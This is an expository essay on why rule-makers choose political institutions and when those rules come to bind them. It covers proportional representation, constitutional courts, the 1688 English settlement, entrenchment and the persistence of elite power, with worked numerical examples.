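The Philadelphia debate over new states shows several of these motives. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed limiting the number of new states so that they could never outnumber the existing ones on the Atlantic coast. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the delegates were providing for their grandchildren, who might well live in the West. George Mason of Virginia had argued a few days earlier that new states should have equal treatment because it was right in itself. Elster classes Mason's argument as reason and Sherman's as an appeal to long-term personal interest.

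### Behind a veil of uncertainty

Sherman's argument is close to one the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) made in *The Calculus of Consent*. They argued that even a selfish person has a reason to choose lasting rules that treat everyone tolerably well. He knows whether he will pay a tax when he votes on it, but when he chooses how the country will decide on taxes for the next fifty years, he can't know how often he will be on the losing side.

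Suppose a rule lets each member of the majority gain $100 by making everyone else lose $150 each. A person with probability p of being in the majority can expect 100p − 150(1 − p) dollars each time, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. A politician who is 90% sure of winning the next vote expects to gain $75 and will like the rule. Over several decades his chances may be closer to 50%, and at 50% he expects to lose $25 each time and should oppose it. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, call this uncertainty about one's future position a veil of uncertainty. The veil is thicker for rules that are general and hard to change, because their makers know less about where they will stand when the rules apply.

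Shvetsova described a different effect of uncertainty, in which politicians try to help themselves but misjudge how. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, politicians know how little they can foresee, so they don't try to rig the rule.

McGuire found that the framers' personal interests had more to do with particular clauses than with the Constitution's overall design. One would expect this if the framers could predict how particular clauses would affect them better than they could predict the effects of the overall design. A slaveowner in 1787 could see quite well what a clause on the slave trade would mean for him, but he would have had much more trouble predicting whether his grandchildren would be better off with one chamber or two.

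But delegates could partly foresee whom the design of the government would benefit, too. In Dougherty's study, those from the southern and large states could see who was likely to control each chamber, and Pope and Treier found that economic interests influenced the debates on representation. Sobel goes further and argues that McGuire's book shows no real constitution can satisfy the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of people choosing principles without knowing who they will be. That seems right, but Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires only enough uncertainty to weaken the influence of self-interest, and the amount of uncertainty can vary from clause to clause.

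Their argument has a deeper limit, because uncertainty protects only people whose position the choosers, or people they care about, might one day be in. Sherman could imagine a grandson in Ohio, but no delegate had to worry that his grandson would be a slave. A thick veil of uncertainty would therefore not have protected enslaved people.

### From votes to effects

Even a perfect record of every vote would show only whether the framers' interests affected the rules they chose, not whether those rules went on to affect behaviour.

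The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Southern delegates wanted this clause, for obvious reasons. Whether it prolonged the trade depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed, which suggests that the clause had been holding Congress back. This evidence comes from what Congress did twenty years after the Convention, and the delegates' bonds and slaves have no bearing on it.

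Some rules with selfish origins turn out to be useful in ways nobody planned. Elster's most blatant example of personal interest is the Czech constitution of 1992. Many observers believed that Czech politicians included a Senate so they could offer seats to members of the Czechoslovak federal parliament, who had to vote to abolish their own jobs before the country could split. After the members did so, the politicians went back on the deal and held no Senate elections, and three years later there was still no Senate. According to two legal scholars whom Elster cites, this left the Czech Republic with a single chamber that nobody could dissolve, which made its government more stable.

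## Why do ruling parties change electoral systems and create courts that can overrule them?

The framers wanted to replace a government they thought was failing. A ruling party has less reason to change the rules, since the existing rules put it in power. Yet in the early twentieth century many European governments gave up the electoral systems under which they had won, and since then many governments have created courts that can strike down the government's own laws. Both decisions need explaining if people choose rules they expect to like.

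### Divided parties and proportional representation

Under plurality voting, each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under proportional representation (PR), a party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the votes. Belgium adopted PR in 1899. Germany, Italy and all the small European states had adopted it by 1919, but Britain, the United States, Canada and New Zealand did not.

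In *Setting the Rules of the Game*, the political scientist Carles Boix (1999) attributes the difference to what the old parties expected to happen once all men could vote. Suppose the Socialists have 40% of the vote in every district, and the Liberals and Conservatives, who have governed until now, have 30% each.

| | Votes | Seats under plurality | Seats under PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 40% | 100% | 40% |
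| Liberals | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Conservatives | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Plurality would wipe out both old parties, the Conservatives and the Liberals, while PR would give them 60% of the seats between them. One could survive under plurality if 11 points' worth of the other's voters switched to it. But with the two parties level, nobody knows which one to rally behind.

If the Liberals had 38% and the Conservatives 22%, Conservative voters could see that the Liberals were the party with a chance of stopping the Socialists. The Liberals could expect to pick up those votes, so they would want to keep plurality. If the Socialists had only 20%, the old parties could safely go on competing with each other. So Boix expects PR where the newcomers are strong and the old parties are evenly matched.

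The British Labour Party changed its position on proportional representation (PR) much as this reasoning would suggest. Until 1921 most Labour MPs favoured PR. By 1923–24 Labour had overtaken the Liberals, and an overwhelming majority of its MPs opposed PR.

Boix tested the argument on 22 countries that were democracies for at least part of the interwar period. He measured each electoral system by its effective threshold, roughly the share of the vote at which a party has an even chance of winning a seat. This threshold is 35% for single-member districts and can be below 1% under PR. He measured "threat" as the socialist share of the vote multiplied by the effective number of old parties. In the effective number, two equal parties count as 2, but a party with 90% of the vote and a rival with 10% count as only 1.2.

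| | Socialist vote | Effective number of old parties | Threat | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.6% | 2.10 | 0.08 | 35.0% |
| Italy | 17.6% | 2.03 | 0.36 | 7.5% |
| Belgium | 14.9% | 2.75 | 0.41 | 4.8% |
| United Kingdom | 22.5% | 2.46 | 0.55 | 35.0% |
| France | 20.7% | 4.79 | 0.99 | 32.9% |
| Sweden | 44.0% | 2.75 | 1.21 | 8.8% |
| Germany | 34.8% | 6.02 | 2.09 | 1.8% |

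Across all 22 countries, threat and geographical size together accounted for 61% of the variation in thresholds. The United States, Sweden and Germany fit well. Belgium and Italy fit poorly because they faced less of a threat than Britain but adopted PR anyway. Boix argues that Belgian voters were too committed to their own parties to rally behind anyone else's, which may be true, but his measure doesn't capture that commitment.

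### Could the old parties have used runoffs?

In *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*, Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) think Boix's explanation is wrong. They point out that seven countries, including Belgium, Germany and Italy, already held runoffs, in which voters see the first-round result before voting in the second. In the example above, one of the old parties would face the Socialists in the second round and win by 60% to 40%.

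Runoffs would save the old parties as a group but not individually. Boix had noted that if two old parties are equally strong, each has an even chance of losing all its seats to the other, so even a slightly risk-averse party would prefer PR. Cusack and colleagues reply that party strengths varied across districts, so both parties would have led in some. This reduces the danger for most parties, but not for one whose support is spread thinly.

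They also found a problem in Boix's own numerical example. The more moderate of the two old parties should prefer plurality, because it can govern alone if its rival stands aside, whereas under PR it would have to share power. In a later reply, *Electoral Markets, Party Strategies, and Proportional Representation*, Boix (2010) put more weight on the differences between the old parties. A party that expects non-socialist voters to unite behind it has little reason to support PR, while the others have good reason to.

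His statistical result was fragile. Cusack and colleagues dropped three countries without suitable data and used earlier elections for some of the others, so that the figures predated the switch to PR. The effect of threat shrank and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because Sweden's socialist share was 15% in the earlier election, compared with 44% in the later one. When they measured directly how far the largest old party led the next, the effect almost disappeared.

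### Employers and unions

Cusack and colleagues offer a rival, economic explanation. A worker who trains for years on one industry's machines can't easily use those skills elsewhere, and a firm that buys the machines depends on workers who can run them. The firm could cut wages once the workers have trained, or the union could strike once the firm has paid for the machines. Both sides therefore want rules on training, bargaining and unemployment pay that will survive a change of government. Proportional representation gave each side a party of its own and a say in the parliamentary committees that wrote those rules.

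In Britain, craft unions tried to limit the supply of skilled workers, and employers saw little to gain from sharing power with them. Right-wing parties kept plurality voting as a defence against redistribution. This helps with a puzzle in Boix's account, which holds that the right adopted PR to contain the left. PR would have been a poor way to do that, because later research associates it with more centre-left governments and more redistribution.

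To test their idea, Cusack and colleagues counted how many of five features each of 18 countries had around 1900: a guild tradition, widespread rural cooperatives, coordinated employers, industry-wide or centralised unions, and a large export sector that relied on skilled workers. In the 17 countries where they could compare the two theories, adding this count to a model based on threat raised the share of variation explained from 7% to 83%.

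That is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight countries scored 5 and six scored 0, so the test is close to a comparison of two groups. The six that scored 0 were Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and almost anything else they had in common, such as British political traditions, would fit the result nearly as well.

Some individual cases are more persuasive. The Catholic party in Belgium had its own majority, yet it accepted PR in 1899 and so saved the Liberals from near-annihilation. In Germany the Social Democrats introduced PR after the old regime fell in 1918, partly because they feared that the right-wing parties would combine under the old system. Neither case fits well with Boix's theory that old parties adopted PR to protect themselves from socialists.

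### Checking the history

In *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, Kreuzer (2010) checked both theories against historians' work. He disputed 12 of the 90 yes-or-no entries behind the economic index, added seven East European countries, and concluded that Boix's findings held up better.

In *Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation*, Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2010) rejected 11 of the 12 corrections and accepted the other, about Finland's exports. They also argued that the added countries, apart from Czechoslovakia, were neither industrialised nor properly democratic, and that their theory requires both.

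The entry for French farming, for example, depends on what one means by a cooperative. Kreuzer noted that agricultural associations grew rapidly in France from the 1890s. In their *Web Appendix for “Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation”* (2010), Cusack and colleagues replied that landowners, clergy and officials ran most of these associations, so they are not evidence that peasants could organise themselves. Both descriptions could be accurate. Cusack and colleagues accept that making all 12 changes together would damage their statistical results.

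They did accept Kreuzer's complaint that they had left out politicians. In their revised account, party leaders with close ties to organised farmers, employers or workers could not credibly appeal to anyone else's voters. As elections became more competitive, PR let these leaders keep their seats without appealing to those voters. In both theories, party leaders now choose PR because the old system endangered them, but the theories still differ on where the danger came from.

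Neither theory fully accounts for how some countries adopted PR. Swedish conservatives accepted votes for all men in exchange for PR, so each side's position on one reform depended on the other. In Switzerland, PR came through a popular initiative, so the ruling party did not choose it. With about 20 countries that differ in so many ways, statistics alone are unlikely to settle the question.

### Which came first, the parties or the system?

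Political scientists have long taught that plurality rule tends to produce two large parties and that proportional representation (PR) lets more parties flourish. In *It's Parties That Choose Electoral Systems*, Colomer argues the reverse, that countries adopt PR because they already have many parties. His data cover 219 elections in 87 countries since the nineteenth century. In the 37 countries that switched from a majority or plurality system to PR or a mixed system, the effective number of parties averaged 3.9 in the last election before the change and 4.3 in the first one after it. In first elections under plurality or majority rules, the average was 2.8.

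So most of the difference between the two groups existed before PR, which makes it a selection effect. Some of the earlier parties may have formed because politicians expected PR, but probably not all of them did.

Colomer also found that a switch is more likely where there are more parties. His figures imply a probability of about 50% with three effective parties and 61% with four. These aren't the odds for a typical country, because he deliberately included 37 elections that came just before a switch and only 33 from periods of stability.

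Colomer accepts that causation runs in both directions. A small change in the number of parties doesn't mean that PR has little effect. In the example where the Socialists have 40% of the vote, all three parties exist before and after the reform, but the Socialists win every seat under plurality and need a partner to govern under PR. The old parties choose PR entirely out of self-interest, because it changes who governs.

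### How Poland's communists lost an election they had designed

Parties can also get these calculations badly wrong. In early 1989 Poland's communist government negotiated a partly free election with Solidarity, the banned trade union that led the opposition. The communists and their allies reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the lower house (65%) for themselves. They let the opposition compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. Candidates for these seats needed a majority of the votes, with a runoff if nobody got one.

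Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The communist party held only 173 of the reserved seats and relied on two smaller parties that had followed it for decades. In August those two parties, which held 103 seats, changed sides. Together with Solidarity they had 264 seats, a clear majority, and Poland soon had its first non-communist prime minister since the 1940s.

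Marek Kaminski's *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (1999) argues that the communists overestimated their popularity and would have done much better under a different voting method. A party with 25% support in every district can expect to win no seats under majority rule, but about 25 of 100 under proportional representation. The communists didn't know it, but they were in much the same position as the old parties in Boix's theory.

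This illustrates Shvetsova's point that makers with incomplete information may choose rules whose effects they don't want. The communists' interest in keeping power can explain why they proposed the deal, but not its result. The electoral rules weren't the only cause of that result, because the communists were also deeply unpopular and the Soviet Union did not intervene.

### Courts as insurance

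A constitutional court can strike down laws that an elected majority has passed. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), compares such a court to an insurance policy for the ruling party that creates it. The court limits what the party can do while it governs, but protects it from its successors if it loses power.

Suppose a court costs a governing party 20 points per term, because it blocks some of the laws the party wants. In opposition, the same party gains 40 points per term, because the court stops the new government from closing its newspapers or prosecuting its leaders. If p is the party's chance of holding office in any future term, the court is worth this much to it per term:

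40(1 − p) − 20p = 40 − 60p

The average gain is positive if p is below two-thirds. A party with an even chance of winning gains 10 points per term on average, while one with a 90% chance loses 14.

But a party in office loses the first 20 points immediately. If it looks only one term ahead, the court is worth 20 − 60p, and the party will want it only if its chance of winning is below one-third. If it looks ten terms ahead, the cut-off rises to 63%. So parties that expect to be around for a long time should be more willing to create courts, even if they are fairly confident of winning.

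Ginsburg compared three Asian countries that became democracies at about the same time. South Korea wrote a new constitution with a strong constitutional court in 1987, when three politicians all had a serious chance of becoming president. The winner that December got about 37% of the vote, and his two main rivals got 28% and 27%. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition, the court was much more cautious. Mongolia's former communists expected to keep winning, and the 1992 constitution let parliament reject the court's first ruling in a case, although the full court could then overrule parliament.

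Three countries can't establish a general pattern, and these three differed in many other ways. Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later looked for one across 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their paper, *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), found that electoral competition helped to predict when countries adopted constitutional review. It found no such support for the idea that countries adopt it because they are federal or because their neighbours have it. This is much stronger evidence about why courts exist than about what they do, since a party may create a court to protect itself after losing power and find that the court doesn't protect it.

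South Korea's court has at least ruled against its makers' political successors. In 2017 it unanimously removed President Park Geun-hye, whose party descended from the one in power when the court was created.

### Courts as a refuge for those losing power

In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), the political scientist Ran Hirschl argues that elites who fear losing their majority move important decisions to courts, whose judges tend to come from the same background and share their values. Business leaders support the move because they expect judges to protect property, and judges support it because it gives them more power. His argument is a little like Beard's, though Hirschl gives more weight to political power and values.

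In Ginsburg's account, evenly matched parties can all want a court, whereas in Hirschl's, one side wants it much more than the other and has to create it before it loses power. Suppose, in the insurance calculation, that the judges share the present government's outlook, so the court takes only 10 points from it per term in office and gives it 60 per term in opposition. An elite with a 10% chance of governing would gain 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 10 = 53 points per term, compared with 34 from the neutral court. The group about to take over would face a court that often blocks its plans and seldom helps it.

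South Africa is probably Hirschl's best example. The National Party, which represented mainly white voters, had governed since 1948 and had shown little interest in a bill of rights until it could see that majority rule was coming. The constitution of 1993 included a bill of rights and a constitutional court, and the party won only about 20% of the vote in the 1994 election. However, the African National Congress, which won that election, had included a bill of rights in its constitutional guidelines of 1988. Many of its members had suffered under a government that no court could restrain, so they had their own reasons to want a bill of rights.

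Hirschl's other cases are Israel, Canada and New Zealand. In Israel, he argues, a secular elite that was losing electoral support turned to the Supreme Court. Parliament passed two basic laws on rights in 1992, one of them by 32 votes to 21 in a chamber of 120. The court ruled in 1995 that they allowed it to strike down other laws, and some politicians said they had never intended that. If so, at least some members voted without foreseeing what the law would do, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan. New Zealand's bill of rights is a weaker case, since it doesn't let judges strike down statutes.

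Hirschl also found that, in rights cases, judges in the four countries were much more willing to protect people from state interference than to order the state to provide housing, welfare or better working conditions. We would expect this if elites had turned to courts to protect themselves, but judges trained in the common law might have ruled in much the same way whoever had empowered them.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All four countries strengthened judicial protection of rights, so we can't tell from them how often threatened elites don't do this. Ginsburg's three countries at least ended up with courts of different strength. Both theories could also be right, with competition explaining some courts and decline explaining others.

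In either account, the court matters most when its makers have lost power. The new government may want to do what the court forbids. If it obeys, its own interests can't easily explain why, though it might obey because it expects to need the court later.

### How much freedom should leaders have?

In *Endogenous Political Institutions* (2004), the economists Philippe Aghion, Alberto Alesina and Francesco Trebbi treat courts, second chambers and special majorities as ways of setting how large a minority must be to block a leader. The larger that minority must be, the more insulated the leader is.

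Suppose 40% of citizens would lose from a useful reform, and 80% would lose if the leader handed public money to his friends. If blocking a measure takes 30% of citizens, those who would lose will block both. If it takes 90%, they can't block either. If it takes more than 40% but no more than 80%, they can block the theft but not the reform.

The people who write a constitution don't know these numbers in advance. In the model, they should give leaders more freedom if they expect valuable reforms, and less if they fear that a leader will exploit them. If the government can compensate the losers from a reform, fewer people will want to block it.

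All this assumes that citizens choose the rule together behind a veil of uncertainty. But a group that expects to supply the leader will want more insulation than is good for everyone else. In this theory, then, a leader may be powerful because citizens badly wanted reform or because one group wanted to dominate the rest, and we can't tell which from the amount of insulation alone.

*Electoral Rules and Minority Representation in U.S. Cities* (2008), by the same economists, offers a better test of whether self-interest shapes electoral rules. In a city with ten council seats, a white majority and a black minority might vote for different candidates and live in different neighbourhoods. If the minority is 30% of voters, the majority can win all ten seats in citywide elections, whereas separate districts would give the minority about three. If the minority grows to nearly half, citywide elections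 become risky for the majority, which could lose every seat if a few of its voters stay at home. Separate districts would guarantee the majority about half the council.

A majority that cares only about seats should therefore favour citywide elections while the minority is small and switch to districts as the minority approaches half. The economists found a pattern consistent with this in American cities and towns between 1930 and 2000, particularly in the South. While black voters were still a minority, districts gave them more seats than citywide elections would have, even where white politicians had adopted districts to protect their own seats.

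## How can a rule come to bind the people who made it?

A majority that adopts separate districts to protect its seats benefits from the rule immediately. It is less obvious why anyone would adopt a rule that will later stop them from doing something they want to do, or why they would obey it then.

### Lending money to a king

Suppose a ruler wants to borrow 100. The money is worth 150 to him, perhaps because he has a war to fight, and he promises to pay back 110. He gains 40 if he repays and 150 if he defaults. The lenders can work this out, so nobody lends and he gets nothing.

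Now suppose there is a parliament that can make default cost him 120, for example by refusing him taxes.

| | Ruler's gain if he repays | Ruler's gain if he defaults | Do lenders lend? | What the ruler ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parliament | 40 | 150 | No | 0 |
| Parliament | 40 | 30 | Yes | 40 |

The ruler is better off with the parliament because it can hurt him. He might well set it up himself, purely to get money, and it would still change his conduct, since without it he would default on any loan he could get. The parliament is a commitment device, a rule that people adopt to prevent or deter themselves from later doing something tempting. It is also a clear counterexample to strong endogeneity, because the ruler's interest in money leads him to create the parliament but would not get him a loan without it.

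The ruler wants the rule only until he has the money. After that he would gain 110 by getting rid of the parliament, if doing so cost him nothing. Michael Munger, in a review for the Independent Institute, writes that the same problem can block a move to democracy. The majority would promise to leave the oligarchs' wealth alone if the oligarchs gave up power, and both sides might gain from the deal. But the majority would then control the rules and could take the wealth anyway. The oligarchs know this, so they stay in power.

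Even without a parliament, a ruler might repay to keep his credit good. Suppose he can take out the same loan every year as long as he has always repaid, and he has a 90% chance of keeping his throne from one year to the next. Honest borrowing is then worth 40 + 36 + 32.4 and so on, which adds up to 400, more than the 150 he would get by defaulting. But if a war cuts that chance to 50%, honest borrowing is worth only 80, and he defaults.

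### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that wars regularly kept rulers from acting on their good intentions, and that England solved this problem by changing its political institutions. They describe why lenders were wary of the earlier Stuart kings. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628.

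In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took control of the Crown's finances. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans, and the Bank of England, founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's permission.

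North and Weingast give two reasons for King William to obey these rules that don't depend on his respect for the law. Parliament had already removed two kings, so he had reason to fear being the third. In return, Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue for him to fight a major war against France. The settlement was as endogenous as the parliament in the loan example, because the wealthy people whom Parliament represented had designed it to protect their property.

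Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that if the government can borrow far more at lower interest rates, lenders must think default less likely.

Later work casts doubt on the timing. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also rose and fell with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier version, they found that the extra interest lenders demanded for default risk even rose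 in the decades after 1688.

This removes the sharp break that would have been the best evidence for North and Weingast's argument, and peace after 1713 and cheaper credit across Europe could explain much of the fall in rates. Parliament may still have restrained the king, since lenders may want to see many years of repayments before they trust a government. But lenders sometimes react faster. The political scientists Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the premium on British debt dropped sharply when Parliament extended the vote in the nineteenth century.

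The theory also has a gap. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that it is not obvious why Parliament should have wanted to protect lenders. He cites the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that the credibility of British debt depended on what members of Parliament wanted and on the coalitions they formed. A veto over default helps lenders only when the people who hold it want lenders repaid.

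### Making a rule hard to undo

Makers often try to protect a rule by entrenching it, which means making it harder to change than it was to adopt. Suppose a rule needs 51 votes out of 100 to pass but 67 to repeal. Its supporters can then lose their majority, falling from 51 votes to 34, and still block repeal.

People may make a rule precisely in order to bind themselves. Constitutions are often described as a nation binding itself, but Levinson notes that entrenchment can also be a way for one group to bind its successors. One of his examples is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which set out the steps American government agencies must follow to change policy. On one account, Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency and wanted to make it hard for Republican appointees to undo the New Deal. But Harry Truman won the 1948 election, so the Democrats who had made the act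 had to live under it until 1953.

Entrenchment on paper can also fail completely. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party passed a law to entrench itself in the courts, whose judges served for life. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans, who had won the election, repealed the law, began impeaching Federalist judges and, as Levinson tells it, frightened the Supreme Court into docility. The judges' formal protection was of little use when so few powerful people were prepared to defend them.

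### Short horizons and surprises

Politicians may also bind themselves, or their successors, without meaning to. A minister with two years left in office may accept a rule that brings her a gain of 10 units a year until she leaves, and then brings the government a loss of 5 units a year for the next twenty years. Her gains explain why she chose the rule, but most of its effects come after she leaves, and she didn't consider them.

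Paul Pierson argues in *The Path to European Integration* (1994) that European governments lost some of their control over the institutions they had created, partly because they focused on short-term concerns. In 1957, for example, France wanted an equal-pay clause in the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. French law already required equal pay, and France feared that countries where employers paid women less would undercut its industries. Governments did little about the clause for years. Then in 1976 the Community's court ruled that a Belgian air hostess could rely on it against her employer, which meant that other women could too. Governments that disliked the ruling could change the treaty only if every member state agreed.

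France's interest in protecting its industries explains why the clause exists but not what became of it. Scholars often infer why an institution exists from what it does. In *The Limits of Design*, Pierson warns that this works only under special conditions: the designers were well placed to get the effects they wanted, people later learned from their mistakes, or competition eliminated the institutions that worked badly.

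### People who come to depend on a rule

An institution that began as a convenience may become very hard to remove. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000), Pierson argues that some courses of action can be almost impossible to reverse once people have started them. Part of the reason is that people spend money and effort adapting to a rule, and would have to do so again under a different one.

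Suppose a party gets a benefit of 10 a year from an electoral system and would get 12 from an alternative. At first the party would switch. Ten years later it has recruited candidates, built local branches and made alliances that all suit the existing system, and rebuilding them would mean a one-time loss of 25. At an extra 2 a year, the party would need more than twelve years to recover that loss. Few party leaders expect to be in charge that long, so the short horizons that lead politicians to adopt a rule carelessly can also stop them from repealing it.

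Other people have a stake in the rule too. Levinson mentions the American tax deduction for mortgage interest, which homeowners defend and which also benefits lenders. In *The New Institutionalism*, the political scientist Robert Bates (2014) describes how an organisation also gains defenders on the inside. Its founders appoint senior people who believe in its goals. Junior staff accept low pay in the hope of promotion and eventually become too old to start again elsewhere, so their prospects depend on the organisation's survival.

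The two groups of staff may be defending different things. In a safety inspectorate, for example, staff who believe in its goals will want it to inspect properly, while those who need the job will want it to continue. This may give the second group a reason to go easy on the companies they inspect, if those companies can get the inspectorate closed down. An organisation can become permanent in this way while its rules restrain people less and less.

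Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, think Pierson's account is too vague about this. More people may benefit from a programme without being any more willing or able to support it. To know whether a rule is getting stronger, they argue, one has to know why people follow it and whether the rule is changing those reasons. They call the relevant circumstances quasi-parameters, which people treat as fixed from day to day although the institution slowly alters them.

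In the loan example, the ruler repays because default would cost him 120 and gain him 110. Suppose the loans help merchants grow rich, and the merchants fill Parliament and raise the cost of default to 200. The ruler would then repay even if a war made the money worth 180 to him. Greif and Laitin call such an institution self-reinforcing because it widens the range of circumstances in which people will follow it.

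But suppose the ruler spends the borrowed money on an army, which makes Parliament a little more afraid of him each year, so that the cost of default falls by 3 a year. He repays for three years, but in the fourth the cost is down to 108, and he defaults. This institution is self-undermining, and an outsider who watched only his repayments would have had no warning.

Why people support an institution also affects how it ends. Greif and Laitin cite the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's comparison of the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party owed its position to successful policies, and after it lost an election it could still recruit people and compete. The Italian party had relied on patronage, and it virtually collapsed after it lost and scandals revealed how it had rewarded its supporters.

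### Getting the old outcome back by other means

Besides obeying, breaking or repealing a rule, the options considered so far, the people under it may be able to leave it in place and get what they want in some other way. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the idea that chosen rules acquire a force of their own. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models it formally.

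They distinguish de jure power, which formal rules give people, such as a vote or a veto, from de facto power, which comes from money, force, organisation or being hard to replace. A company's staff and investors can therefore have de facto power without a seat on the board, as OpenAI's do. When a reform takes de jure power away from an elite, the elite has a reason to acquire more de facto power to make up for it.

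Suppose a few landowners would gain 100 by holding down farm wages. They can buy influence by bribing officials or hiring armed men, at a cost of 1 per unit. Whether they get their way depends on how much more influence they have than the farm workers, and on luck. The workers are too numerous and scattered to organise a fund of their own. A reform then gives them the vote, which is worth 15 units of influence.

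| Landowners' lead in influence | Chance of getting their way | Net gain before the reform | Net gain after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 − 0 = 20 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| 10 | 45% | 45 − 10 = 35 | 45 − 25 = 20 |
| 20 | 65% | 65 − 20 = 45 | 65 − 35 = 30 |
| 30 | 70% | 70 − 30 = 40 | 70 − 45 = 25 |

Before the reform, the landowners do best with a lead of 20, which they get by spending 20. Afterwards they still do best with a lead of 20, but they have to spend 35 to get it. Their chance of controlling wages is 65% in both cases, so the workers have gained only the vote and the landowners have wasted 15. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and suggest that such spending may help explain why many democracies have had disappointing economic growth.

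If the vote were worth 50 units, a lead of 20 would cost 70 and bring in only 65. No other lead in the table would be worth its cost either, so the landowners would give up. In the full model, too, a moderate reform may achieve nothing while a large one succeeds. A moderate reform can even backfire, because the winners also choose the next period's political system, and the more the elite loses under a democracy, the harder it will fight to end it.

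The landowners fully offset the reform only under the strong assumptions that influence costs them the same in a democracy as before and that each extra unit costs as much as the last. If bribes and threats work less well in a democracy, the landowners regain only part of what they lost. The model therefore shows that a rule can be useless even when everyone fully obeys it, but it gives no reason to think this is usual.

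Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. Constitutional amendments abolished slavery in 1865 and prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race in 1870. When Northern troops left, the landed elite used violence, intimidation and restrictions on workers' movement to keep control. The South largely kept its plantations and its low-paid, uneducated workforce, and stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

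The old outcome did not fully return, because landowners no longer owned the people who worked for them. The vote also had some effect while troops were there to protect it, and more than 1,500 black men held public office in the years after the war. From 1890 onwards, southern states rewrote their constitutions to add poll taxes and literacy tests, which they would hardly have done if black people's right to vote had made no difference. The amendment of 1870 remained in the Constitution, and Congress relied on it in 1965, when it passed the Voting Rights Act and sent federal officials to enforce it. A rule that powerful people have evaded for decades may still be useful to someone later if nobody has repealed it.

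In Acemoglu and Robinson's view, the revolution of 1688 turned out differently because it both gave Parliament more de jure power and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges, which changed who had the money to buy influence. Their model suggests that a reform is more likely to last if it also makes influence harder to buy or reduces what the elite would gain from it.

### Why does anyone obey a constitution?

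Levinson asks why a popular president would obey a constitution that forbids something he and most of the country want. Courts have no army, so the usual answer, that they would stop him, doesn't explain why he would obey them. Levinson quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Thomas Hobbes thought in 1651 that law couldn't bind a sovereign, since he could repeal any law that troubled him.

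James Madison had a similar worry about the US Constitution. He thought a list of rights would be a "parchment barrier" that a determined majority would ignore. He put more faith in dividing the government into branches with separate interests. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why a majority that would ignore a right would accept a Senate. Riker made the same objection about procedures. Levinson thinks most social scientists have done no better than Madison, because they tend to define institutions as things that last and then use them to explain why other things last.

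One of his own answers is that a rule can help people coordinate. Suppose a million people would each join a protest against a president who abused his power, but only if they expected the others to turn up. If they have to judge for themselves what counts as abuse, they will disagree and most will stay at home. If the constitution says that the president's term ends on 20 January and he is still in office on the 21st, everyone knows that it is time to protest, and knows that everyone else knows it. The text cannot enforce itself, but it can help people who have the power to enforce it act together. According to North and Weingast, England's Declaration of Rights worked in a similar way, by helping to set out what a king would have to do to lose his throne.

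Levinson also answers the question he put to Madison. A structure produces many decisions, and nobody knows in advance what they will all be. He imagines a university department, split into two hostile camps, that leaves hiring to an appointments committee. Either camp might have the votes to overrule the committee on a candidate it dislikes. But if it did, the other camp would do the same next time, and the department might never hire anyone. People can accept losing one decision if they expect to win others. A rule that settles a single question, such as a right, gives the losers less reason to accept the loss.

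That argument no longer holds if the same people lose every time, as black southerners did for most of a century. Coordination also doesn't help when people disagree about whether the president has broken the rule, or when most of them want him to break it.

Levinson's explanations rely mainly on what people stand to gain, though he also allows for habit. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson overlooks political morality, since people may obey partly because they feel morally obliged to accept the community's decisions. This could explain why some people obey when they would gain money or power by refusing. It is hard to tell how many people obey for this reason, since their public statements are as poor a guide to their motives as constitution-makers' statements are to theirs.

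### When does a rule bind?

Anyone who wants to escape a rule can break it, change it or get around it, and will presumably choose the way that loses them the least. So a rule binds people when they would lose more than they gain by every way out. In the loan example, breaking the rule costs the ruler 120 and gains him 110, so he would be bound if that were his only way out. But if he can also bribe a majority of Parliament for 60, he isn't bound, and raising the penalty for default to 500 would make no difference.

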